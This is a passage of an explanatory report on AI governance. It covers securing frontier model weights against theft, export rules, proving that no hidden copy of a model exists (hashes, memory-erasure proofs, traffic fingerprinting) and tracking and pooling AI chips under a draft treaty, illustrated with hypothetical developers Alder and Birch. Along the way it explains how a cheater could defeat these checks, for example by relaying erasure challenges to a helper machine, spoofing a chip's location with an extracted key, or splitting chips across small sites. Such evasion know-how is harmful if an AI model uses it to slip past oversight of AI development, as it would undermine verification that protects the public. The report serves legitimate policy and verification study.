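Both sides seem to be partly right. A token takes up about four bytes as text, so a 1-megabit connection carries roughly 31,000 tokens a second. That is about as much as 160 H100s can generate with Alder's model, and more than enough for researchers asking questions. But ten million customers who each receive twenty replies of a thousand tokens a day need an average of 74 megabits a second. At that speed, a terabyte file could be sent out in thirty hours. Compressing the text to a quarter of its size would allow a lower limit, but the file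 could still be sent out in five days.

A company with many customers therefore has to rely more on monitoring outgoing data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) points out that checking a model's outputs can limit how much leaks through them but cannot stop leaks entirely, because the server has to send its customers something. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* adds that monitoring tools designed for ordinary office networks may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre. Stopping the machines to investigate an alarm is also expensive because it leaves thousands of chips idle.

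### What tight security costs

Training across several sites would be affected most, because the sites regularly have to exchange updates that can be as large as the weights. Sending a single terabyte would take 93 days at Alder's limit. Under the SL5 draft, anything too large for the outgoing connection has to travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work with one such delivery a day, but acknowledge that the rule may make training across distant sites impossible.

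Alder could avoid the problem by putting all 50,000 of its training chips in one place, but it would then depend on a single site and need enough electricity there to run them all.

Research would also slow down, because every new program for an enclave needs testing and approval, and people in one team may not know what another has learned. Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as US intelligence agencies do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Moving engineers to remote data centres would be unpopular, so the SL5 draft lets them work from secure offices in cities such as San Francisco.

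Customers might lose access altogether. The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network, and Thiergart listed whether a developer could continue serving a model at SL5 as an open question. RAND had recommended research into special hardware that would hold the weights and return only answers, much as banks' sealed devices use secret keys without revealing them. Until such hardware exists, Alder would probably have to choose between selling a model and protecting it from the most capable states.

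The SL5 draft accepts this because it expects the most valuable models to be used mainly inside the company for AI research. SL5 would make such a model very hard to steal, but it would not limit how much AI research Alder does with it.

### What developers say, and what outsiders can confirm

Developers publish few details of their security, partly because the details would help an attacker. Anthropic has been more specific than most. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had introduced more than a hundred controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. It intended the controls mainly to stop non-state attackers.

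In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, compared the plans that the other two leading American developers had published as of 2025 and was unimpressed by both. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, so its plan did not cover criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

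Plans are only weak evidence of practice, since a company may do more or less than it promises. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have some SL4 measures and that some companies were far behind. She based this on her contacts with the industry and stressed that none of it was public.

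By 2026, senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI were contributing to the SL5 draft. Their participation shows that the companies take the threat seriously, but the draft states that participation does not imply endorsement, and it is not evidence that either company has adopted the measures. The Institute for Security and Technology says that current industry best practice falls short of SL5.

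Outsiders have been able to confirm very little beyond this. Mowshowitz's complaint about the evaluators' limited access applies here too, and the dated commitments under the White House accord do not cover where weights are kept.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care to see what stronger checks might look like. They found voluntary measures would impose the least burden on AI companies but produce the weakest security. A law with mandatory standards could require the strongest security. It would let officials inspect sites, test defences by trying to break in, protect whistleblowers and suspend a developer's operations. It would also cost the most and might slow innovation.

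Nevo gives two reasons to think that competition alone won't produce enough security. If a foreign state quietly sabotages a model for use in a future war, the public bears most of the harm and the company's profits may not change. And a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. He proposes that American intelligence agencies attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, and that the government build highly secure data centres for tens of billions of dollars.

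The SL5 draft lets a company's chief security officer certify its buildings, but it also asks whether that gives meaningful assurance. It would not give a foreign rival like Birch that assurance, because Birch would have little reason to trust an inspection by Alder's own government, and even less to trust Alder's word.

### Access without transfer

Developers can control copies most easily by never handing over the weights. With hosted use, the weights stay on machines that Alder controls or rents, and customers send requests and receive answers. Alder can keep records, close accounts and withdraw the model. A bank that insists on having the model on its own premises gets more privacy, but Alder then has to trust the bank's security as well as its own.

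Staged release also limits the number of customers. A developer might first offer a model to a few organisations that defend computer networks, then admit others once it has seen how people use it. OpenAI's tiers for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 are recent examples. The developer can still reverse a mistake at that stage, but it can't undo publishing the weights. A drawback is that the developer chooses who benefits, and independent researchers may have to wait for access.

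Offering a model only as a hosted service does not prevent distillation. RAND recommends limiting how many answers a customer can get with one set of login details, but this does little to stop a rival that can open thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### Export rules for weights

Governments can also forbid developers to send weights abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. There were exceptions for published weights and for companies from the United States and close allies. Alder's model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have been just over this threshold.

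Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the many countries it placed in a lower tier. Export controls were still applied to AI models in 2026, as the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed.

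A rule like the one from January 2025 can stop Alder from opening a data centre in a country that Alder's government distrusts, or from selling a copy to a customer there. It does little against theft, because thieves ignore licensing requirements and customs officers cannot see a file crossing a border. It also applies only to developers that one government can regulate.

A fixed compute threshold would also become less effective over time. If training keeps getting more efficient at the earlier rate, a developer could match Alder's model two years later with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and export the weights without a licence.

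## Can anyone prove that no hidden copy exists?

Good security and export rules make new copies less likely, but Alder can't use them to find out whether Birch already has one somewhere. If the two agree to delete a dangerous model or hand it to a custodian, each will want to know that the other hasn't kept a copy, the way an armed group might hand in some of its rifles and bury the rest.

Birch can easily prove that it has a file. An inspector with a reference copy picks a few thousand positions at random and asks for the weights there, which Birch can supply only if it has access to the file. To prove that it has no copy, Birch would have to open up every drive in the world that could store a terabyte, including drives the inspector doesn't know about. Any test covers only the devices that Birch presents or the inspector finds. No technique removes this difficulty, though several reduce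 the number of places where a copy could be.

### What a hash identifies

A cryptographic hash is a short code, often 256 bits long, that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Birch can therefore give Alder the hash of its model without revealing any weights, and later prove that a file it presents is the one it registered.

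The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that protected hardware could confirm that the weights in a safety test are the ones the developer trained or deployed. That could catch a developer who swaps in a weaker model for testing. The institute cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-funded state.

A hash is nearly useless for finding a copy that someone wants to hide. If Birch changes one of a trillion weights by the smallest possible amount, the hash changes completely and the model works as before. Compression, fine-tuning and encryption also change the hash. Inspectors could compare the weights themselves and allow for small differences, but a well-encrypted file looks like random noise. A matching hash proves that the file is there, but if inspectors find no match, they know only that this exact version isn't on the disks they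 searched.

### Filling the memory

With a proof of secure erasure, inspectors don't look for the file at all. They make the device store so much other data that there is no room left for it. Computer scientists developed the method for cheap internet-connected gadgets that might contain malicious software. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a simple version with three phases:

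1. The inspector generates fresh random data as large as the device's memory, and the device writes this data over whatever was there.
2. The inspector asks for the block of data at a random position and times the reply, then repeats this many times.
3. The inspector accepts the proof if every block was correct and every reply met the deadline.

The data has to be random because the device could compress anything more regular and save some space.

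If Birch tries to keep its one-terabyte model on a server with 15 terabytes of storage, only 14 terabytes of the random data will fit. Each question then has a 1 in 15 chance of asking for a missing block. The chance of answering all *r* questions is (14/15)*ʳ*, which is about one in a thousand for 100 questions and one in a million for 200. Bursuc and colleagues prove a limit of nearly this form, with small additions for lucky guesses.

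The proof fails if the server can get fast outside help. Birch could send the random data to a second machine, leave the model where it was and relay every question. Earlier protocols assumed that the device was isolated, which in practice meant jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal enclosure. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, showed that a minimum distance between the helper and the inspector can replace isolation. Under standard mathematical assumptions about attackers, a protocol exists for any fixed minimum distance, but none works if the helper can be arbitrarily close.

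Bursuc and colleagues calculated a cheater's chances more exactly. In their model, the helper has unlimited memory and can advise the device before every question, but it can't help between the question and the deadline because the signal would take too long. They also found that a cheater could beat an earlier timed protocol by discarding data that it could no longer need for the remaining questions.

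Sending 15 terabytes to every server would be slow, so the second protocol sends only a short seed. The device uses it to compute a series of hashes, each of which depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with the results. A cheater who leaves some out has to recompute them when asked, and the way the hashes depend on each other makes that take longer than the deadline allows.

### Erasure on AI servers

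*Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes adapting the seed method to AI hardware. In the first full trial, on a Raspberry Pi hobbyist computer, the program overwrote the whole attached drive and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Based on tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, the post estimates that overwriting the working memory of one newer GB200 unit would take about 43 minutes. Overwriting 15 terabytes of disk as well could take more than a day. In one test, a drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160 over a full terabyte because its fast cache soon filled up.

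Every connected device has to go through the process at the same time, or Birch could move the model from a disk still waiting its turn to one that had already passed. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey leaves open how to wipe it. The wiping software needs some space on each server too, probably less than a gigabyte. Alder's 50,000 training chips would fill 6,250 servers of eight chips each, and a gigabyte left over on each of a thousand servers could hold the whole one-terabyte model.

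The timing is harder still, because the deadline for each reply has to be very short. samdorey's calculations allow a millisecond, as a cautious limit on how much a cheater could recompute. But a signal can travel through 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back in that time, so a real deadline would have to be far shorter to rule out help from a server in the next rack. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives roughly 0.1 microseconds for a server to read its own memory and 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from a neighbour. Equipment can in principle measure that difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration in which a probe on the network used it to tell one server's memory from another's. Until someone does this, inspectors would probably have to disconnect the machines physically.

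If all this works, the inspectors know that particular devices held almost nothing but the inspectors' own data at a particular moment. They could then start monitoring a data centre from a clean state, but they would learn nothing from this about a drive that someone had removed from the building the day before.

### Destroying drives and keys

Shredding a drive thoroughly enough leaves nothing on it that even a forensic laboratory could recover, whereas Bursuc and colleagues say their method isn't designed to prevent forensic recovery. But neither shredding nor commercial erasure shows whether copies exist on other drives. A sample certificate from BitRaser, which sells erasure software, identifies one 128-gigabyte drive by model and serial number and gives the erasure method and date. A technician can honestly sign such a certificate without knowing whether anyone copied the drive beforehand.

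Destroying an encryption key disables every copy encrypted with that key, wherever the copies are. NIST, the American standards institute, accepts this as a way to erase encrypted media. If Birch had encrypted every copy with one key from the beginning, destroying that key would disable even forgotten backups.

But the inspector then needs to know that nobody kept the key and that nobody ever saved the decrypted weights. A 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper as 64 characters, so it is much easier to hide than the model. Destroying the key is convincing only if sealed hardware created it and never released it, or if Birch and a custodian each held part of it from the start.

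### Records of where the weights went

Inspectors have to rely on indirect evidence to learn about copies elsewhere. They might begin with Birch's storage and transfer logs, but Birch writes those itself and could leave entries out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a record that Birch couldn't secretly edit. Devices on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world would compute hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. Birch couldn't make up innocent-looking data afterwards because it wouldn't match the hash.

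If each hash covers a megabyte, copying a terabyte creates a million records. Inspectors who check one record in ten thousand would expect to see about a hundred pieces of the transfer. Birch could encrypt the pieces, but it would then have to explain why unreadable data left the building. Storing the traffic for later checks should be cheap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that storing the data customers send and receive would add around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model.

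Developers also move weights between their own sites for legitimate reasons. A commenter on Cankaya's draft suggested that inspectors could match hashes to check that whatever leaves one monitored data centre arrives at another.

These records start on the day someone installs the equipment, and they don't cover a drive in an employee's bag. They will also produce false alarms. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show whether someone cheated or a chip made a stray error, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated every fault as a violation. Old copies raise the same problem. Birch might have forgotten a backup or a file on a researcher's laptop, and an inspector who found it would struggle to tell whether Birch had hidden it deliberately.

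The best custody records begin when training does. An inspector who is present from the first step, while the weights are still random, knows that no earlier copy of the model exists. Cankaya suggests having developers register a hash of every checkpoint and of the training data used along the way. With monitored cables and searches at the door, inspectors could then follow each copy from creation to deletion.

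In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour a similar approach for models in use. Because monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, they suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

This could give rivals reasonable confidence about future models, but not about existing ones. If no outsider was watching when Alder saved its 280 checkpoints, no later inspection can establish where they all went.

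### Witnesses and familiar answers

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claims. An employee can lead inspectors to a cupboard that doesn't appear in any network record. But witnesses are more useful for exposing secrets that involve many people. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and operators, whereas one trusted person can copy a model in an afternoon. If hundreds of employees deny knowing of a copy, a company-wide scheme becomes less likely, but their denials are weak evidence against a copy that one executive made or that an intelligence service took without telling the company.

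Inspectors may also recognise a forbidden model by its behaviour. Someone who has the original can give it and a suspect service the same prompts, then compare their answers or, better, the probabilities each model gives to possible next words. Close agreement on many prompts would be strong evidence of a copy. But fine-tuning a copy changes its answers, and a distilled model may resemble the original even though nobody copied any weights. The test also requires access to a running model, so it can't detect a file in storage or a service that only Birch's own staff can use.

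### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if the things listed in it are as stated, and complete if nothing is missing from it. In a report on its inspections, the UN's nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2013), describes a right and an obligation to check both. The aim is to give credible assurance that states have neither diverted declared material nor hidden any nuclear activities. For model weights, a hash or an erasure proof can help show that a declaration is correct, but neither can show that it is complete.

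The IAEA traditionally began by checking whether states' declarations were correct. In 1991 it uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should also check whether declarations are complete, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021). Some states have since challenged the agency's authority to check completeness, which is a good reason to write that authority plainly into any agreement on AI. The IAEA concedes in an article that inspectors can't do this effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned.

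Even with that cooperation, inspectors often can't determine whether a state has undeclared nuclear material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

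The IAEA also has an easier object to look for, because enriching uranium takes industrial plants and leaves physical traces. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a study of 24 of the agency's tools, describes the itemised lists that inspectors can use to compare what a plant should have with what is there. Such an inventory can show that a kilogram of plutonium is missing, but it still balances after someone copies a model, because the original is still there.

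Krawec proposes similar lists for data centres, covering storage drives as well as chips, but rates their feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand them. The agency's cross-checking may be easier to adopt. The agency compares a state's reports with inspectors' findings and other information, such as news reports and tips from other governments. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* outlines a similar system for AI. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong.

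If inspectors have followed a model since the first day of training, they could aim to show that they have accounted for every copy of its weights. For older models, they could honestly report only that the declared copies are accounted for and that they know of no others.

### Can control of compute stand in for control of copies?

A hidden copy may not matter very much, because Birch can't use it without chips. If the inspectors know where the chips are and what they are doing, Birch may have nowhere to run it.

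This is a good argument about large-scale use. To serve millions of customers or train a successor, Birch would have to use declared chips that inspectors monitor, or build a large hidden data centre.

Inspectors would still have to notice the forbidden model among the permitted work on declared chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the electric current a chip draws can reveal undeclared work. It cites an earlier study that used current to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on model families new to the detector. Distinguishing a forbidden model from a permitted one of the same size is likely to be harder, because both do nearly the same arithmetic. Inspectors would probably need to re-run random samples of the recorded work to tell them apart, as Cankaya proposes.

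The argument fails for anything a few chips can do, such as running a single copy of a model like Alder's on sixteen H100s. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting sites with few AI chips, but warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because many of them could work together on one training run. Their example of a small-to-medium amount of compute is 5,000 chips, over 300 times what Birch would need to run its hidden copy. A limit on scale gives little protection against harms that take only one success, such as a new pathogen or a break-in at a power company.

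Small models are even easier to hide. A model with 30 billion weights at half a byte each takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, and a register of AI chips is unlikely to include every gamer's computer. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), rivals could build workable checks for data centres, but detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles.

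Birch could also use its hidden copy to teach a small model one dangerous skill. On 32 H100s, Alder's trillion-weight model would take at least 18 days to generate ten billion tokens of examples. Training an existing 30-billion-weight model on them would take less than two more days. The small model might be far worse than Alder's at everything else, but that wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted that skill.

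Compute control also limits the use of a hidden copy only while the agreement lasts. If Alder deletes its model, Birch secretly keeps one and the agreement collapses a year later, Birch can load its copy onto all its chips the same day. Alder would have to train a replacement on its 50,000 chips, which would take the full ten weeks if research had not advanced in the meantime, or about three and a half weeks if training had kept getting more efficient at the earlier rate. A head start of that length could be worth cheating for if AI had begun to build its own successors. It would be worth much less in an ordinary commercial race, provided Alder still had its chips.

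## Can AI chips be counted and gathered into known sites?

Limits on compute can make up for hidden copies of weights only if inspectors know where the chips are. Chips are much easier to count than copies, because a chip is in one place at a time and making another takes a factory. Suppose factories have made a million H100s, registered sites hold 940,000, and inspectors have seen 40,000 destroyed. Then 20,000 are missing, and inspectors can't tell from the count where they are or whether someone hid, lost or discarded them.

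### Why chips are easier to track than files

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names three suppliers of the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors at these companies' plants would see nearly every new chip before anyone could hide it.

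Large numbers of chips are also hard to conceal once they are running. An H100 draws 700 watts, or roughly a kilowatt with its share of the server and cooling, so Alder's 50,000 training chips would need about 50 megawatts day and night. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of.

### How a chip can drop out of the record

A new AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, produces the processor. A packaging plant joins it to the memory, and a server manufacturer installs it, often with seven others. A distributor then sells the server to a data centre. Under an agreement to track chips, the data centre would enter each chip's serial number and location in a register.

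The record can be wrong from the start if the foundry doesn't know who is really ordering the chips. A front company could order them for a buyer who isn't allowed to have them. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave foundries and packaging companies extra procedures for checking their customers. The bureau tightened these checks in November 2026. For designers from China and certain other countries, it removed two of the ways a foundry could show that an advanced chip was not a controlled data-centre chip, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

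Smugglers usually divert chips between the distributor and the data centre. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

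Chips can still leave their registered site through theft, resale or the repair trade. A repair shop might fix a chip that its owner has written off as broken, so a register has to track every chip until someone witnesses its destruction. A customer in another country can also rent a chip over the internet while it stays at its registered site.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Transformer pointed to a good deal of evidence that AI chips were being diverted, including open sales of H100s at a market in Shenzhen, fraud charges against three men in Singapore, and a Financial Times investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. This contradicts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

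The total number of chips smuggled into China is much less certain. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* estimates that 140,000 high-performance chips were smuggled in during 2024 alone, nearly three times as many as Alder used for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says the total is probably between 100,000 and a million H100s, which could supply between two and twenty developers the size of Alder.

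Customs and export officials are unlikely to narrow the range by themselves. In 2025 the United States had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council.

### Checking a chip's location

A chip that can sign messages with its own secret key could help prove where it is. In the method Grunewald describes, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a question and times the signed reply. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server.

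Suppose Birch buys chips for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the trusted server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. If someone has moved the chips to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, their replies will take at least 26 milliseconds. Birch can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but it can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because the network may be busy. A chip that never replies may be in China, in a warehouse or broken.

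The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key, because a machine in Malaysia could then respond in place of a chip in China. Scher and colleagues think today's chips are too weak to withstand such an attack by a state. They add that existing chips would need new software for location tracking, which owners could decline to install. Location checks therefore look more useful against commercial smugglers than against governments. The checks don't show what a chip is doing or who is renting it.

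As of mid-November 2026, US law did not require location checks on AI chips. A White House plan recommended in July 2025 that the government explore them, but did not specify how they would work or what they would cost, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would make exporters report any chip that turned up outside its authorised destination. On 12 November 2026, the chairmen of three House committees were still asking Congress to include the act in the annual defence bill, National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access* reported.

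### Export controls and rented chips

Before November 2026, American exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies based in China or certain other states wherever those companies operated, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

These controls let Chinese developers rent chips in third countries until 19 November, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in China, Russia, Iran or another restricted country. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and scores 15,840, so the limit equals about 758 H100s.

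The rule limits training much more tightly than use. At the practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second each, 758 H100s could complete about 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. They would take more than twelve years to match Alder's training run, but they could run 47 copies of the finished model at once.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several sites, because linked data centres that work as a single pool count together. A customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies would be harder to catch. Training one model across all the chips would be awkward, but each group of 700 could run its own copies of a model.

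Suppliers also have to find out who owns the data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if the data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Data centres that already rent restricted amounts of compute to these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

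Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. American companies there are exempt if they send Washington monthly reports that include each shipment's product, quantity and destination. These reports will form a partial register of chips that only the US government can read. Malaysia also plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then question a site that declared 2,000 H100s but drew ten megawatts, because 2,000 H100s use only about two.

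The November rule formally rescinded the unenforced January 2025 framework, including its licence requirement for exporting model weights. The US government has thus extended its controls on compute while dropping a general control on weights.

These rules are open to public comment until 19 January 2027 and could change. The Chinese government has no reason to help the US government count Chinese chips under them, and it learns nothing from them about how many chips American companies have.

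### A draft agreement to gather the chips

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, that describes what a joint count might involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet.

Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if they work on the same task or if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second.

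Each country would have 120 days to register the number, type, location and serial numbers of these chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days after that. Anyone who wanted to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until the coalition's technical body certified their destruction.

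The owners would keep their chips. Alder's large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added, while a company with a few dozen chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them over a network. Governments could encourage this by buying chips or offering cheap electricity. They could also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

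Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and sales to countries outside the coalition would normally be forbidden. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, presents a diplomatic problem because many states don't recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects its nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

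The draft also limits training:

- A run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
- Models that existed before the agreement could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

Alder's original run, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was 120 times the limit. The draft would therefore let Alder keep its model in service but not train another near that scale.

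Scher and colleagues want the chips in known places because they don't trust the security features of existing chips enough to rely on remote monitoring. They think suitable features might take another two to five years to develop. Until then, the only alternative they see to gathering the chips is destroying them.

### Is a cap of sixteen chips too low?

The cap on undeclared chips is meant to make an illegal training run impractically slow. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves half of that in practice, 16 chips manage 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Reaching the draft's limit would take them

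10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 4 years.

Scher and colleagues arrive at two years because they assume less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. At the slower rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run when the draft appeared, would take about 2,000 years (6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds).

One could object that a cap giving such a long time is needlessly strict. The models from those large runs had not caused a catastrophe, so perhaps it would be enough to ensure that nobody could match them in secret within 50 years. A cap of 64 chips would achieve this even if better methods cut the compute needed to a tenth, because 2,000 years divided by four and then by ten is 50. Training a model also takes several times as much memory as running one, which makes secret training harder.

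The reply is that a tenfold improvement wouldn't take long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites about the same yearly improvement in training efficiency as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, roughly threefold, and adds that more recent data suggest faster improvement. At threefold a year, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, and in less than six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 5 × 10²⁶ at the start.

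This counters the claim that 64 chips would be safe for 50 years, but it also makes the choice between 16 and 64 less important, because four times as many chips equals about fifteen months of progress at that rate. Either cap would depend on the draft's separate ban on research into more efficient training, which inspectors would have to enforce largely through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

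A cap above 16 H100s would spare more universities and small companies from inspection, although few hobbyists would notice the difference, since 16 H100s cost around 500,000 dollars in 2025. A higher cap would also be easier to enforce. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above that size, but its plan for finding them allows two years for those with fewer than 100 chips.

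Birch could also try to evade the cap by splitting its chips among many small sites. A thousand separate sites with 16 chips each would hold 16,000 H100s, and each site would look legal to an inspector who saw only that one. The draft forbids this and also bans research into training across scattered sites. To enforce the rule against splitting, inspectors would have to discover that the sites had the same owner or were being operated together.

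Neither cap would stop someone with a hidden copy of Alder's model from running it, and removing the model's safeguards takes far less compute than a training run that would need approval.

### Which part would fail first?

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that someone must monitor any place with enough compute to break an agreement. They give inspectors three tasks: to prevent forbidden work on monitored chips, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find any large group of existing chips that nobody has declared.

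They reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, including Scher and colleagues' draft. Seven would use on-site inspectors, and seven would keep a register of chip locations. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips, and two have no measures for finding hidden capacity. Only Scher and colleagues' draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. A listed measure may not work, so these counts mainly show which problems the proposals neglect.

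The proposals also differ on how much compute is dangerous. Four of them would make training illegal above a set limit, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two. Alder's run would exceed the two lower limits and need a licence under the other two proposals.

More efficient training would force these thresholds down, so Koopmanschap and Barten ask which of the three tasks would become impossible first. They think inspectors could keep control of monitored chips even at low thresholds, because each chip is under observation and the operator can cut power to the whole building as a last resort. Checking what the chips are doing without switching them off is a separate, harder problem.

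Koopmanschap and Barten are also fairly optimistic about new chips. So few plants can make them that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. Evading this with a secret factory is not realistic today, though it might become so if much simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous model. But this optimism assumes that the governments concerned cooperate. China has an emerging chip industry, and inspectors could enter its plants only with the Chinese government's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

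They conclude that the search for hidden capacity would fail first. Inspectors can observe declared chips however low the threshold is, but smaller undeclared sites are harder to find.

### How much of today's stock is known

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI to show how much can be learned from public information. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China but not to particular companies. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners.

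A chip's owner may be known even when its location is not. The sites in Epoch's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15 per cent of the chips, or about three million. Governments could find at least that many, because the catalogue covers only the largest sites and relies on public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite pictures. A government could also demand sales records and send inspectors.

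Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for twenty simultaneous training runs like Alder's, although nothing suggests that one owner has them all.

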